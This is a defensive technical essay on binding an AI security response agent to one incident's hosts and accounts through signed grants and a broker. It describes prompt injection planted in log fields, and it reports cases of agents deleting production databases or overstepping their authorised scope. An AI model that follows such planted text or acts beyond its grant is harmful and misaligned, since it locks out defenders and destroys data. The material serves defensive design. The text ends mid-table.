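# Limiting a security response agent to the hosts and accounts in one incident

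## What a response agent can do, and what tying it to one incident changes

A response agent is software that contains attacks on an organisation's computers. When an attacker takes over a laptop or steals a password, the agent cuts the laptop off from the network or locks the account so the attacker can't keep using it. Security analysts used to do this by hand or with fixed scripts, but now a language model often reads the evidence and picks the action. Organisations can't predict where an attacker will appear, so they usually give the agent permission to act on every computer and account, and leave that permission on all the time. A narrower arrangement gives the agent a credential that works only on the computers and accounts involved in one incident and stops working when the incident ends.

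### Alerts, incidents and two kinds of agent

A host is any computer on the network, from a laptop to a virtual server. Most company hosts run an endpoint agent, a small program (not a language model, despite the name) that records which processes start and which addresses they contact, and carries out commands from a central console. These records go into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, along with sign-in records and network logs. According to GovTech Review's *ACSC releases advice on implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which summarizes the Australian government's guidance, a SIEM is meant to collect scattered data in one place and alert people early enough for them to intervene.

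An alert is a signal that some event looks malicious. A single attack tends to set off many alerts, on different machines and from different detection tools. Microsoft's Defender software automatically groups alerts that seem related into an incident, which the security team also uses as a case file to manage and document its response. The hosts and accounts that the alerts refer to are the incident's entities. The grouping is an inference, and when the software opens the incident, nobody has yet established that every alert in it comes from the same attack.

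In a hypothetical company with 4,000 hosts and 5,000 accounts, an attacker takes over workstation WS-112. The attacker uses an employee's account, j.ortiz, to move from there to a second workstation, WS-140, and then uses the account svc-backup to reach the file server FS-03. Svc-backup is a service account, used by a program rather than a person, and this program copies the company's files every night. The SIEM groups the resulting alerts as incident 4417, whose entities are these three hosts and two accounts.

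An investigation agent working on incident 4417 reads logs and alerts and reports what it finds, but it cannot change anything. A response agent carries out containment, meaning any action that stops the attacker from using a host or account further. These two jobs need very different amounts of access. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an account of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation: where permissions were too narrow the agents reasoned from half the picture, and where permissions were broad, small mistakes had large consequences. That is a single self-reported account, but it points to a sensible split. The investigation agent can read across all 4,000 hosts to find out where the attacker went, while the response agent's power to change things stays small. (Broad reading carries a risk of its own, since whatever an agent can read may leak through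 its output.)

### What containment does to the people and services affected

Isolating a host disconnects it from the network. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the host stays connected to the Defender service, so analysts can keep monitoring it and release it later, and they can also leave Outlook and Teams working. The person using WS-112 sees a notice that the machine has lost its network if it runs Windows, but not if it runs macOS or Linux. Apart from any exceptions the analysts allow, that person has no mail, shared files or web access until somebody releases the machine.

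Isolating FS-03 is a bigger step because everyone who keeps files there loses access to them at once. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software also blocks the traffic of every virtual machine it hosts. Microsoft warns that hosts that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from full isolation, and it supplies a script for freeing Windows machines that have stopped responding. Trend Micro, which sells a similar product, recommends excluding critical machines from certain response actions because they could obstruct key operations.

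The mildest common action on an account is to end its sessions, which signs it out everywhere. j.ortiz can sign back in within a minute, but so can an attacker who knows the password. A password reset shuts out someone who has only the old password, but sessions that are already open may stay open, so responders often do both. The employee then has to get a new password from someone before going back to work. Disabling the account blocks every new sign-in until an administrator turns the account back on, so j.ortiz can do little work in the meantime.

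Resetting or disabling a service account is more disruptive than doing the same to a person's account. No user is there to enter a new password for svc-backup, so after a reset every job that stores the old one fails until an administrator updates it. Disabling the account stops the nightly backup, possibly without anyone noticing. The company might find out only when it needs the backup, which is most likely in the days after an attack.

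Responders generally want to act on hosts and accounts together. Microsoft argues that each kind of action covers gaps in the other. For example, once an attacker's code is running on a machine, acting against the user's account doesn't remove it. Responders also want speed. Microsoft presents its automatic isolation with a case at the direct-selling company QNET, where Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first detection, without an analyst. Correlating the alerts and choosing the action took 102 of those seconds, and the isolation itself took 12. Microsoft chose this incident to present its own product, so the case doesn't show how often isolation goes this well. But it explains why organisations want software that acts without asking, and why requiring a person to approve every action would lose much of the benefit.

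### Standing authority

A response agent attaches an access token, a string of characters that represents its permission, to each request it sends to a security product. The product checks the token, typically its signature and expiry time, instead of asking for a password. The token's scope limits the operations it can be used for, such as isolating a machine. A scope often specifies only the operation and leaves the choice of machine open, as Microsoft's Machine.Isolate permission does. Microsoft's isolation call takes a bearer token, an access token that works for whoever presents it, so anyone who copies the agent's token can use it until it expires.

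An agent has standing authority when it holds such permission whether or not there is an incident. Nothing outside the agent then ties an action to the incident that prompted it. The example request in Microsoft's documentation includes the comment "Isolate machine due to alert 1234", but the comment is plain text, and a caller could enter the same words with the identifier of any machine in the company.

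So a bad decision can affect any host or account the agent has authority over. Some bad decisions are simple errors. Microsoft reports 99% precision for the verdicts behind its automatic isolation, and even if that figure is right, about one isolation in a hundred hits a healthy machine. Attackers can cause other bad decisions. A language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel, and attackers write much of what a response agent reads, including file names, command lines and the text of phishing emails. Jarmak lists log entries among the places where an attacker can plant instructions, a technique called indirect prompt injection. If a file name reads as an order to disable the security team's accounts, an agent with standing authority over 5,000 accounts might follow it and lock out the company's own defenders.

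### Why the prompt is the wrong place for the limit

The easiest fix would be to tell the agent in its prompt to touch only the five entities in incident 4417. This is worth doing because better prompts make bad requests rarer, but every one of those requests remains possible. Jarmak uses the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorise something new. The instruction doesn't reduce the blast radius, because the same process still holds the same credentials.

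*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases and their instructions did not stop them. One agent, on the Replit platform, did so during a declared code freeze. Another, at PocketOS, hit a credential problem during a staging task, found a token whose permissions were far too broad in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. In all three cases, the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. Three anecdotes about coding agents cannot establish a failure rate for response agents, but the PocketOS case suggests that a limit has to cover every credential the agent can get at, including those left in files. The problem has not gone away with newer models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September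 2026 after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) builds on the distinction between what a model requests and what happens as a result. Suppose an assistant is summarising report.txt, a planted instruction tells it to delete the file, and the model requests the deletion. Whether the file is deleted depends on the service that receives the request, which may allow the deletion for a credential with broad rights and refuse it for one that permits only reading. In Hagverdiyev's main experiment, narrowly scoped credentials blocked every out-of-scope request, though they did not stop the models from making such requests.

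Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that a policy engine outside the model check each tool call and refuse calls by default.

### The rule, applied to incident 4417

A response agent's action goes through only if a current grant for this incident includes both the action and its target. A grant is a permission for one incident. It specifies who may do what to which entities, and until when. The hosts and accounts in a grant are its entity list.

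The rule requires a grant to name both the action and the target. If a grant named only actions, the agent could take them against any host or account until the grant expired. Naming only targets would let it disable j.ortiz when ending the sessions was enough. The grant must also be current, so the permission expires rather than staying in place in case the agent needs it again. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, warns against leaving access in place this way in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*.

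*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes nearly the same test for software that attacks a client's systems, with consent, to find their weaknesses. A signed grant lists the permitted targets and actions, and nothing during the session can widen it. I think penetration testing is the easier case, if only because the client and tester can agree on the targets beforehand. In an incident, the list has to come from the alerts while the attacker is still active.

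For the invented company, the difference in reach looks like this:

| | Standing authority | Grant for incident 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts the agent can isolate | 4,000 | 3 (WS-112, WS-140, FS-03) |
| Accounts it can sign out, reset or disable | 5,000 | 2 (j.ortiz, svc-backup) |
| Possible pairs of action and target | 19,000 | at most 9 |
| Period | always | until the grant ends |

The last count assumes one action per host and three per account. The grant may well allow fewer than nine pairs, for example by not including permission to disable svc-backup.

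Microsoft caps isolation requests at 100 a minute and 1,500 an hour. If nobody intervened, an agent with standing authority that went badly wrong could still send isolation orders to 1,500 of the company's hosts in 15 minutes and to all 4,000 in a little over two hours, while the grant would limit it to isolating three.

Those three can still cause harm, because the grant does not improve the agent's judgement inside the entity list. If the grant permits isolating FS-03, the agent can cut the whole company off from its files for a bad reason. The grant can also delay the agent when it is right. Suppose the attacker moves from WS-140 to WS-201, a workstation that is not on the list. An agent with standing authority can isolate WS-201 as soon as the evidence comes in, but the agent with the grant has to wait until WS-201 is added to the list. With an attacker as quick as the one at QNET, even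 a few minutes could be enough for the next payload to run.

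## What the per-incident credential must say

A grant is a short file that the response agent attaches to each request. The issuer, a service that neither the response agent nor the investigation agent controls, writes and signs it. A broker sits between the response agent and the security products, compares each request with the grant, and forwards only what the grant allows. The broker can't trust the response agent's claims about the incident, so the facts it needs must be in the grant or in records the agent can't change.

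Suppose that in incident 4417 the company lets the agent isolate WS-112 and WS-140 and reset j.ortiz's password without asking anyone. The agent needs a person's approval to isolate the file server FS-03 or disable the backup account svc-backup.

### Why the grant lists pairs

The simplest grant would list the actions (isolate, reset, disable) and, separately, the five entities. The broker would then accept every listed action on every listed entity it can apply to. The agent could isolate three hosts and reset or disable two accounts, which makes seven possible actions, when the company wanted to leave it only three. The four extra ones include isolating FS-03 and disabling svc-backup. If the issuer removed those two entities from the list, the agent could still disable j.ortiz. Removing the disable action as well would leave the right three, but a person's approval for FS-03 or svc-backup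 would then have no entry to attach to. The grant would also allow too much again if the company let the agent disable one account but only reset another.

The same multiplication occurs in OAuth, the standard that many web services use to issue access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an extension of OAuth by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a permission as a structured object that covers every combination of the values in its fields. In its example, an application that asks for "read" and "write" on "contacts" and "photos" in one object gets all four combinations. If it should only read contacts and only write photos, it has to send two objects. A grant can therefore use one object per entity, listing several actions if the agent may take all of them on that entity, such as resetting j.ortiz's password and ending the account's sessions.

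### The grant for incident 4417

Written as JSON, a common text format for structured data, the whole grant could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "aud": "https://broker.example.com",
  "sub": "response-agent-2",
  "jti": "grant-8c41",
  "incident": {"number": 4417, "version": 3},
  "nbf": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "max_actions": 6,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "<hash of the agent's public key>"},
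  "authorization_details": [
    {"type": "containment", "actions": ["isolate"],
     "identifier": "host-3f9a", "approver": "rule-12"},
    {"type": "containment", "actions": ["isolate"],
     "identifier": "host-71c4", "approver": "rule-12"},
    {"type": "containment", "actions": ["reset"],
     "identifier": "acct-b207", "approver": "rule-15"},
    {"type": "containment", "actions": ["isolate"],
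     "identifier": "host-e650", "approver": null},
    {"type": "containment", "actions": ["disable"],
     "identifier": "acct-09dd", "approver": null}
  ]
}
```

The five identifiers stand for WS-112, WS-140, j.ortiz, FS-03 and svc-backup, in that order. The first two lines identify the issuer and the broker. The two long numbers are the start and expiry times in seconds since 1970, here 10:00 and 11:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The issuer's signature goes with the file, so the broker detects any change to it.

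The incident number ties each action to a case, and unlike the comment in Microsoft's isolation call, it comes from the issuer. The version matters because incidents change. Suppose a grant issued at 10:00 lists WS-140, and at 10:15 an analyst finds that the alert on that machine was a false alarm. The issuer then moves the incident to version 4, and the broker refuses the old grant. The version should change only when the permitted pairs do. Otherwise every new alert would invalidate the agent's grant, and this would happen most often at the height of an attack.

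The "sub" field identifies the agent. A company may run several response agents, and without this field its logs wouldn't show which of them isolated a machine.

Without an expiry time, the grant would give the agent standing authority over these five entities. A start time is useful less often, but it lets a person approve the isolation of FS-03 at noon and keep the agent from doing it until 18:00, when most employees have gone home.

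The maximum number of actions limits repetition. An agent stuck in a loop could reset j.ortiz's password every minute for an hour, and each request would look fine by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. A limit of six gives the agent one retry for each of the three actions it can take alone. When the issuer writes a new version of the grant, it should subtract the actions already taken. Otherwise, the agent would get a new allowance every time the incident changed.

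The approver is a person or a rule the security team agreed on beforehand, such as rule-12 for isolating ordinary workstations. A null means nobody has approved the pair yet. If the analyst on duty approves isolating FS-03, the issuer writes a new version of the credential with the analyst's name in place of the null. Without this field, the broker couldn't tell which pairs need a person's approval, and nobody could later find out who accepted the outage.

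The "cnf" field contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the agent's public key. The agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so that someone who only copies the grant can't use it. The "jti" field contains the grant's unique identifier. The broker uses it to count the actions taken under the grant, match log entries to the grant, and recognise the grant if the issuer revokes it.

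### The permission test

Let r be a request to carry out action a on entity e at time t, and let G be the grant attached to it. The broker forwards the request only if every line of this formula is true:

```
permit(r, G, t) =
      signature_valid(G)
  AND agent(r) = G.agent  AND  key(r) = G.key
  AND G.version = current_version(G.incident)
  AND (a, e, p) is in G.pairs for some approver p that is not null
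  AND G.start <= t < G.expiry
  AND used(G.id) < G.max
  AND G.id is not in revoked
```

At 10:20, with the incident still at version 3 and one action used, the agent can isolate WS-140. Requests to isolate WS-201 and FS-03 both fail the fourth line, WS-201 because no pair contains it and FS-03 because its approver is null.

The current version, the number of actions used and the set of revoked grants are not in the file. A signed file doesn't change when it is used, so the broker has to keep the count. The broker also has to check and raise the count in one step, since two requests arriving together could otherwise both be checked against a count of five and both go through. If the broker can't look up the current version, it should refuse the request, which means an attacker who disables the incident system also stops the agent. Analysts can still act by hand, but more slowly.

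### Permanent identifiers

The entries use identifiers like host-3f9a because a name or IP address doesn't always refer to the same computer or account. Networks often assign IP addresses temporarily. If the grant listed WS-140's address and that machine went offline, the network could give the address to a healthy laptop, which the agent would then have permission to isolate. An administrator can rename a computer or reuse an old name for its replacement, and an attacker with enough control over a machine may be able to rename it too. Two employees can share a display name.

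A permanent identifier is a string that the organisation's directory or endpoint software assigns to one machine or account and never gives to another. Windows, for example, gives each account a security identifier that stays the same when somebody renames the account. Reinstalling a host may give it a new identifier. The grant then no longer matches the host, which delays containment but doesn't give the agent access to a different machine.

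The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires software to compare strings exactly, with no normalisation, which is another reason to avoid informal names. "WS-112" and "ws-112.corp.example" would count as different hosts even if every analyst took them to be the same one. The issuer should translate names into identifiers once, when it writes the grant, and show the familiar names to anyone who has to approve it.

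### Ordinary scopes and RFC 9396

Because ordinary OAuth scopes don't specify a target, Lodderstedt and colleagues consider them adequate for coarse permissions, such as reading someone's profile, but not for a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. The invented company could define a separate scope for every pair of action and target, but it would need 19,000 of them, and more whenever a computer joined the network.

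RFC 9396 replaces the list of scopes with the "authorization_details" field used in the grant above. Each object in it must have a type, and whoever runs the service decides which fields that type allows. The authorization server, the OAuth counterpart of the issuer, must reject an object that has an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. The containment type should therefore require "identifier". Otherwise, a broker might treat an object without it as permission for any host.

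The standard also lets the server fill in details that the client didn't know. In one example, an application asks to read a medical record without giving its number, the user picks the record, and the server returns the token with the identifier added. A response agent could likewise ask for authority over incident 4417, and the issuer would add the hosts and accounts by its own rules, so the agent would have no part in writing its own entity list.

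The containment type is invented, and Zehavi (2026) observes in the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that RFC 9396 has no metadata for describing such a type. The people who build the agent, the issuer and the broker therefore have to agree on the fields separately. RFC 9396 also offers no general way to compute whether one set of permissions is wider than another, because a value like "write" may or may not include "read". Grants made of pairs are easy to compare as long as no action implies another, because the new grant is wider if it contains an approved pair that the old one lacked.

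A signature prevents changes to the grant but doesn't hide its contents. An attacker who reads the grant for incident 4417 learns that the defenders have noticed WS-140 but not WS-201. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sharing authorization details only with parties that need them, which here protects the response as well as people's privacy.

### Making a copied grant useless

RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how to tie a token to one client, making it a sender-constrained token instead of a bearer token. The agent creates a public and private key pair and signs a short proof with the private key when it requests a grant. The issuer records a hash of the public key in the grant.

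From then on, the agent signs a new proof for every request. Each proof contains a unique identifier, the time, the request's web address and method, and a hash of the token. The broker checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one in the grant. It can also store the identifiers of recent proofs to refuse exact copies. Somebody who finds the grant in a log file can't sign a new proof.

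The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If a product takes the host's identifier in the body rather than the URL, someone able to alter traffic between the agent and the broker could change WS-112 to WS-140, and the proof would still be valid. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this, and the broker would still refuse any host outside the grant.

DPoP also doesn't help against an attacker who controls the agent from inside. Fett and colleagues discuss malicious code running in a web page, which can use the page's key to sign whatever it wants, and they see no feasible defence at that level. A planted instruction that takes over a response agent creates much the same situation. The private key should be kept in the program around the language model, where the model can't print it, but the program will still sign the model's requests. The list of pairs therefore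 has to limit what those requests can do.

### Grants that the holder can narrow

A response agent sometimes hands part of its job to a helper, such as a second agent that only isolates WS-140. The helper should get less authority than the first agent has, and asking the issuer for a new grant takes time. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential designed for this kind of delegation. A macaroon carries conditions, called caveats, and its holder can add more without contacting the issuer.

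The construction uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work back from the code to the key. With a root key K, an identifier id and caveats c1 and c2, the codes form a chain:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, c1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, c2)
```

The first agent receives the macaroon with s1. It adds the caveat "only host-71c4, only until 10:05", computes s2, and passes the caveats and s2, but not s1, to the helper. The helper can add another caveat in the same way. To remove the first agent's caveat, it would need s1, which it can't compute from s2. The service that checks the macaroon uses K to recompute the whole chain and tests every caveat. Since caveats only restrict access, no holder can use one to add WS-201.

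Verifying a macaroon requires the root key, so any service that can verify one can also create one. The broker could therefore issue credentials itself, unless it and the issuer divided the work in some other way. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons, but also shows that ordinary OAuth fields can serve as caveats, with the earliest expiry time applying. For a company with one response agent and no helpers, a signed grant with DPoP is probably enough.

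### Where RFC 9396 falls short

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that structured permissions still don't suit software agents, for three reasons. Each call needs its own permission, so the user ends up confirming every step. Every value must also be known when the permission is issued. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, nobody can write the amount into the permission until the agent has looked up the balance. Finally, the standard has no way to represent a task that spans several calls.

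The proposed alternative, PAuth, starts from a task description that the user signs. Each server uses a language model to translate the description into simple code, then uses that code to derive the call it should expect, such as a transfer of "balance divided by 4". The bank holding the balance signs the figure it returns, so the paying bank can check the arithmetic without trusting the agent. The user is asked about any other call.

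Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. With fully specified descriptions, all 100 tasks ran without a question to the user, and all 634 calls triggered one. With the original, vaguer descriptions, 29 of the 100 tasks also needed the user's attention. The researchers wrote the 634 calls themselves and acknowledge that their tasks were mostly clear and self-contained.

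The first complaint seems too strong for containment. One RFC 9396 request can carry many objects, so the issuer can approve several pairs in incident 4417 at once, and none of them depends on a calculation. The complaint about unknown values applies fully, since nobody could have put WS-201 into a grant before the attacker reached it. But PAuth wouldn't solve that problem either, because the task "contain incident 4417" doesn't determine its targets. A server could accept "every host that the SIEM lists under incident 4417", with the SIEM signing the list. But PAuth assumes only that a server reports its own data truthfully, and a SIEM that does so can still list a healthy host.

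Sharma and colleagues also distinguish a general limit from permission for a specific task. A spending cap of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Similarly, a company rule that the response agent may isolate workstations doesn't entitle it to isolate one that has nothing to do with the incident. The company needs both the general rule and a grant for the specific incident.

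### Permanent identity and temporary authority

An agent needs a credential to request its first grant, but if that credential can also isolate machines, the grant adds no protection. Surapani and colleagues solve this by separating a bootstrap identity, which only proves which software is calling, from the authority to act, which the system issues after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. They favour combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority, but accept that other designs may suit other deployments.

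At the invented company, response-agent-2 keeps one identity for as long as it is in service. The issuer will consider requests made with that identity, but no security product accepts it. Someone who steals it can request grants but still has to satisfy the issuer's rules. The permanent identity also lets the company trace everything one agent did across hundreds of incidents, and suspend the agent by telling the issuer to stop serving it.

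The company could go further and have the issuer write a separate grant for every action. The agent would then hold less authority between actions, but each action would require another request to the issuer. A grant for the incident with a few pairs and a low action limit is a compromise, and the company can still require a single-action grant for actions such as isolating FS-03.

Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement on narrow, task-bound authority as an intuition shared by a few early sources. Their paper reviews the literature, so it can explain the case for the separation but doesn't measure how much harm the separation prevents.

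### Earlier ways of tying authority to work

Linking permission to a piece of work is an idea much older than language models. In *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (1993), Thomas and Sandhu argued for moving beyond rules about which user may use which object and describing access in terms of long-lived tasks. They developed this into a family of models in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (1997), where permissions switch on and off as a task progresses. A grant applies the same principle to an incident, so its authority begins when work on the incident begins and should end when that work ends.

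*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), from Google's security team, proposes something similar for employees and AI agents. In this design, the system decides on each action and each resource separately, and it can consider the person's current work assignment, which might require data about customers A, B and C only. The system extracts such facts beforehand from personnel and project records, partly with AI, so that it can answer requests quickly.

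Their example concerns SalesGenie, an agent that may read sales reports. When prompted by a user who works on financial accounts in the north-eastern United States, it tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. An older check passes because the agent and the user both have valid identities. The new check requires a matching work assignment for documents of this class, so the user must confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. The scenario is hypothetical, and Valente and Zalewski report no measurements. They also call for an industry standard that would make every agent request traceable to an agent, a controlling user and a task, which is close to what the "sub", "approver" and "incident" fields record.

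An incident resembles a work assignment but is created differently. Managers and project systems assign work to employees, usually with little influence from outsiders. Software opens an incident and adds entities to it based on alerts, many of which are triggered by the attacker's own activity.

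## Deciding which hosts and accounts go on the list

Somebody has to choose which of an incident's hosts and accounts go on the agent's list, or write a rule that does, because an incident includes everything its alerts mention. That can include computers the attacker failed to get into and servers that only checked a password. Copying every host and account is the easiest way to fill the list, but it can add dozens of healthy machines, even though Microsoft says Defender won't merge two incidents if the result would have more than 50 entities.

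### Who could write the list

A detection rule is a stored query that raises an alert when log records match it. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, the rule's author also specifies which columns of the result contain hosts or accounts. The rules run at regular intervals or in near real time, so they supply candidates for the list as soon as there is an alert. But a rule uses the result of only one query, and its author chose the columns before the incident began. A rule about failed sign-ins might list the account and the target computer even though the attacker got into neither. The author has the most influence over the candidates, but anyone who can put text into those columns can also influence them.

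The correlation engine quickly groups alerts from many products into incidents. Microsoft explains that Defender keeps comparing incidents after it opens them and merges those that share elements such as users, devices or files. But incidents can share an element without being related. If two incidents both involve the account that the help desk uses to repair laptops, the merged incident may include every laptop from both. Anyone who can trigger an alert containing a shared element can also influence which incidents are merged. The way a team assigns incidents matters too, because Defender doesn't merge two incidents assigned to different people.

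Microsoft requires more than the grouping before it acts. It says that automatic attack disruption, the Defender feature that contains attacks without an analyst, first correlates the signals, then identifies the assets that the attacker controls, and only then contains anything.

An investigation agent can trace activity through many logs, for example from a temporary cloud credential back to the employee behind it. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that investigates access to a decoy cloud storage folder that no legitimate program has a reason to open. In nine of ten staged scenarios, the agent's report named the right account and credential. In the tenth, the intruder paused for 20 minutes, and the system reported the intrusion as two unrelated incidents. Manivannan and Alharthi scored the reports themselves and did not compare the agent with another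 system.

The reports took four to five minutes. The agent spent about 95 seconds of that looking things up and writing, and most of the rest was a three-minute wait for the intruder's session to end. The same paper defines a session as ending after 15 idle minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a three-minute wait. At QNET, Defender had isolated the machine after 128 seconds.

Attackers can also influence an investigation agent through the text it reads. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, hid 200 hostile prompts in log lines. A language model recognised 50 of them unaided and 189 with a filter in front of it, but the filter raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Most of the prompts came from general collections of jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show how often an attacker could get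 an agent to name a particular host.

A human analyst can find out things that aren't in any log. The analyst can phone the employee behind j.ortiz and ask who was signing in to WS-140, or may know that the payroll run needs FS-03 tonight. But consulting an analyst takes minutes at best, and longer overnight. The analyst also starts from alerts and agent reports, so a misleading report can mislead the analyst too. An analyst asked to approve 40 hosts and accounts during an attack may not check each one.

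The remaining option is for the issuer to accept candidates from all these sources and check each against the same admission rule, a fixed test based on specific log fields. The rule captures much less than an analyst knows, but it needs only a few lookups, and text in an alert can't change how it is applied. The people who maintain the rule, and anyone who can change the fields it uses, then have influence over the list. A bad suggestion from the investigation agent results in only one failed check. Analysts can still add an entity that fails the rule, as long as the grant records their name as the approver.

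The response agent must not write its own list, because the grant would then restrict it no more than standing authority would. Suppose an attacker plants a file name that persuades the agent to isolate a domain controller, one of the servers that check everyone's passwords. If the agent could edit the list, it would add the domain controller, and the broker would find a valid grant for isolating it. The agent can suggest hosts and accounts like anyone else, but the issuer should not count its explanation as evidence. The agent also must not be able to edit any record that the rule uses, such as an alert's status or a tag on a host.

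### Controlled, attacked or only mentioned

A host or account can appear in an incident because the attacker controls it, because the attacker tried and failed to take it over, or because a log record happened to include it. Containment is meant to stop an attacker from using a host or account, so it is normally justified only for those the attacker controls.

Suppose the attacker got into the j.ortiz account by trying one common password on 300 accounts. All 300 are in the alerts, but disabling them would lock out 299 employees whose accounts the attacker never entered. Those employees may need stronger passwords, which the company can arrange without a response agent. As an exception, an analyst might disconnect a healthy file server to protect it from spreading ransomware, but a person should make that decision because it deliberately causes an outage.

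Defender already labels entities in a similar way. Microsoft's *alertEvidence resource type* lists the roles that Defender can attach to each piece of evidence in an alert. "Compromised" means that the attacker controls the entity, while "attacked" and "scanned" mark targets. "Contextual" marks something probably harmless that turned up as a side effect, such as the ordinary Windows program services.exe when an attacker uses it to start a malicious service. An account that the attacker created is labeled "created" and usually belongs with the entities the attacker controls.

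Other labels are weaker evidence. "Source" and "destination" only give the direction of some activity, so a failed attempt to move from WS-112 to WS-140 could produce the same two labels as a successful one. "Suspicious" means that the entity is suspected of being malicious or under the attacker's control, but this hasn't been established. An entity can have several labels at once, and Microsoft may add more later. An issuer that uses these labels should therefore accept a short list of them by name and treat any it doesn't recognize as no evidence.

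Even the label "compromised" is a detection product's conclusion. The issuer can check it against the underlying log records if it knows which fields to trust.

### Log fields that can count as evidence

Manivannan and Alharthi divide the fields of an Amazon cloud log by who sets their values. Amazon determines the time, source address, access key, account, storage folder, operation and any error code from the request it has authenticated. The client supplies the name of the requested file and the user agent, a string in which a program identifies itself. Amazon copies both into the log unchanged, so an attacker can put any text there, including instructions to a language model.

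Manivannan and Alharthi's system groups events into sessions by address, access key, account and folder only. If it also used the user agent, an intruder could split one session into twenty by repeatedly changing its user agent. They specify further protection for the client's text, such as shortening it and marking it as data before it reaches the model, but their prototype doesn't include this.

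The same division works inside a company network. Useful fields for deciding what goes on the list include the identifier that the endpoint software assigned to a host, the account identifier in the directory's sign-in records, the result of the sign-in, and the time a process started. Command lines, file names and email subjects can help an investigator, but they shouldn't be used to add anything to the list. Some fields are less reliable than they look, such as the workstation name in logs of NTLM sign-ins. In NTLM, an older Windows sign-in protocol, the client supplies that name, so an attacker's laptop can appear in the log as FS-03.

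An attacker can choose some of the values that the platform records. If an intruder tries to sign in to the finance director's account, the directory accurately records the attempt under the finance director's identifier, but this shows only that somebody tried. The admission rule therefore has to require an event that is hard to cause without controlling the host or account, such as a malicious program running on the host.

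The endpoint agent runs on the machine it reports on, so an attacker with full control of WS-112 may be able to send false records from it. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, agents and the central server authenticate each other with certificates, so the server knows which machine a record came from. An issuer can use this to limit the damage from false records. It should accept records from WS-112 as evidence about WS-112, but require confirmation from the directory or another machine before using them to list any other host or account.

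### Matching a log record to the right machine or person

Even a trustworthy field can match the wrong host or account. For example, a company that has bought a competitor may well have two machines called WS-112. Microsoft distinguishes strong identifiers, which identify one entity on their own, from weak identifiers, which do so only when combined. A hostname without its domain, an account name alone, and a private IP address without its network are all weak identifiers.

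Because networks reassign IP addresses, the issuer has to look up which host held an address when the event happened. Many machines can also share one address behind a router that translates addresses. For this reason, Manivannan and Alharthi's proposed procedure for linking separate sessions gives a matching account more weight than a matching address.

Acting on a shared account can cause harm even when the account is correctly matched to the incident. If five technicians use one help-desk account, a password reset locks out all five. The account also links every machine they have worked on, so the issuer shouldn't treat its sign-in to a host as evidence that the host is part of the incident. Windows's built-in accounts are an extreme case. The security identifier of an account such as SYSTEM is the same on every Windows machine and identifies one account only when Microsoft combines it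 with the host.

People often use cloud services through temporary credentials. The Amazon logs show which credential was used for each action, and an intruder can use several in a day. To shut the intruder out, the company has to act on the lasting account behind those credentials. The issuer needs a separate lookup to find that account, and should use the cloud provider's identity records because a credential's name can suggest the wrong owner.

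Poor identifiers can also leave a compromised entity off the list. According to Microsoft, Sentinel can't merge two mentions of one account if an alert gives only the user name, so the same person may appear as two entities. When an alert identifies an account only by a generic name such as ADMINISTRATOR or ROOT, Sentinel drops the account from the alert. Since July 2026, Sentinel's account name field has consistently held only the part before the @ sign. Before that, it sometimes held the full address. A rule that still compares the field with full addresses won't find a match. If someone changes the rule to compare only the part before the @ sign, it may confuse j.ortiz with a j.ortiz at a subsidiary.

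If a lookup returns no entity or more than one, the issuer should leave the candidate off the list and pass it to an analyst.

### A valid format and the wrong target

A company could try carefully checking the model's output instead of using a list. Koutidis and colleagues tested a system that does this. Their 14-billion-parameter model picks an action from a fixed set, such as blocking an address, killing a process or disabling a user, and supplies the target, but it can't write commands. The central server checks that the action belongs to the set and that the target has the right format, then fills in a prepared command. Finally, it scans the command for forbidden programs and for characters that could insert a second command.

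In a live test, the researchers staged three attacks and injected 54 alerts, from which the model produced 41 proposed actions:

| Staged attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
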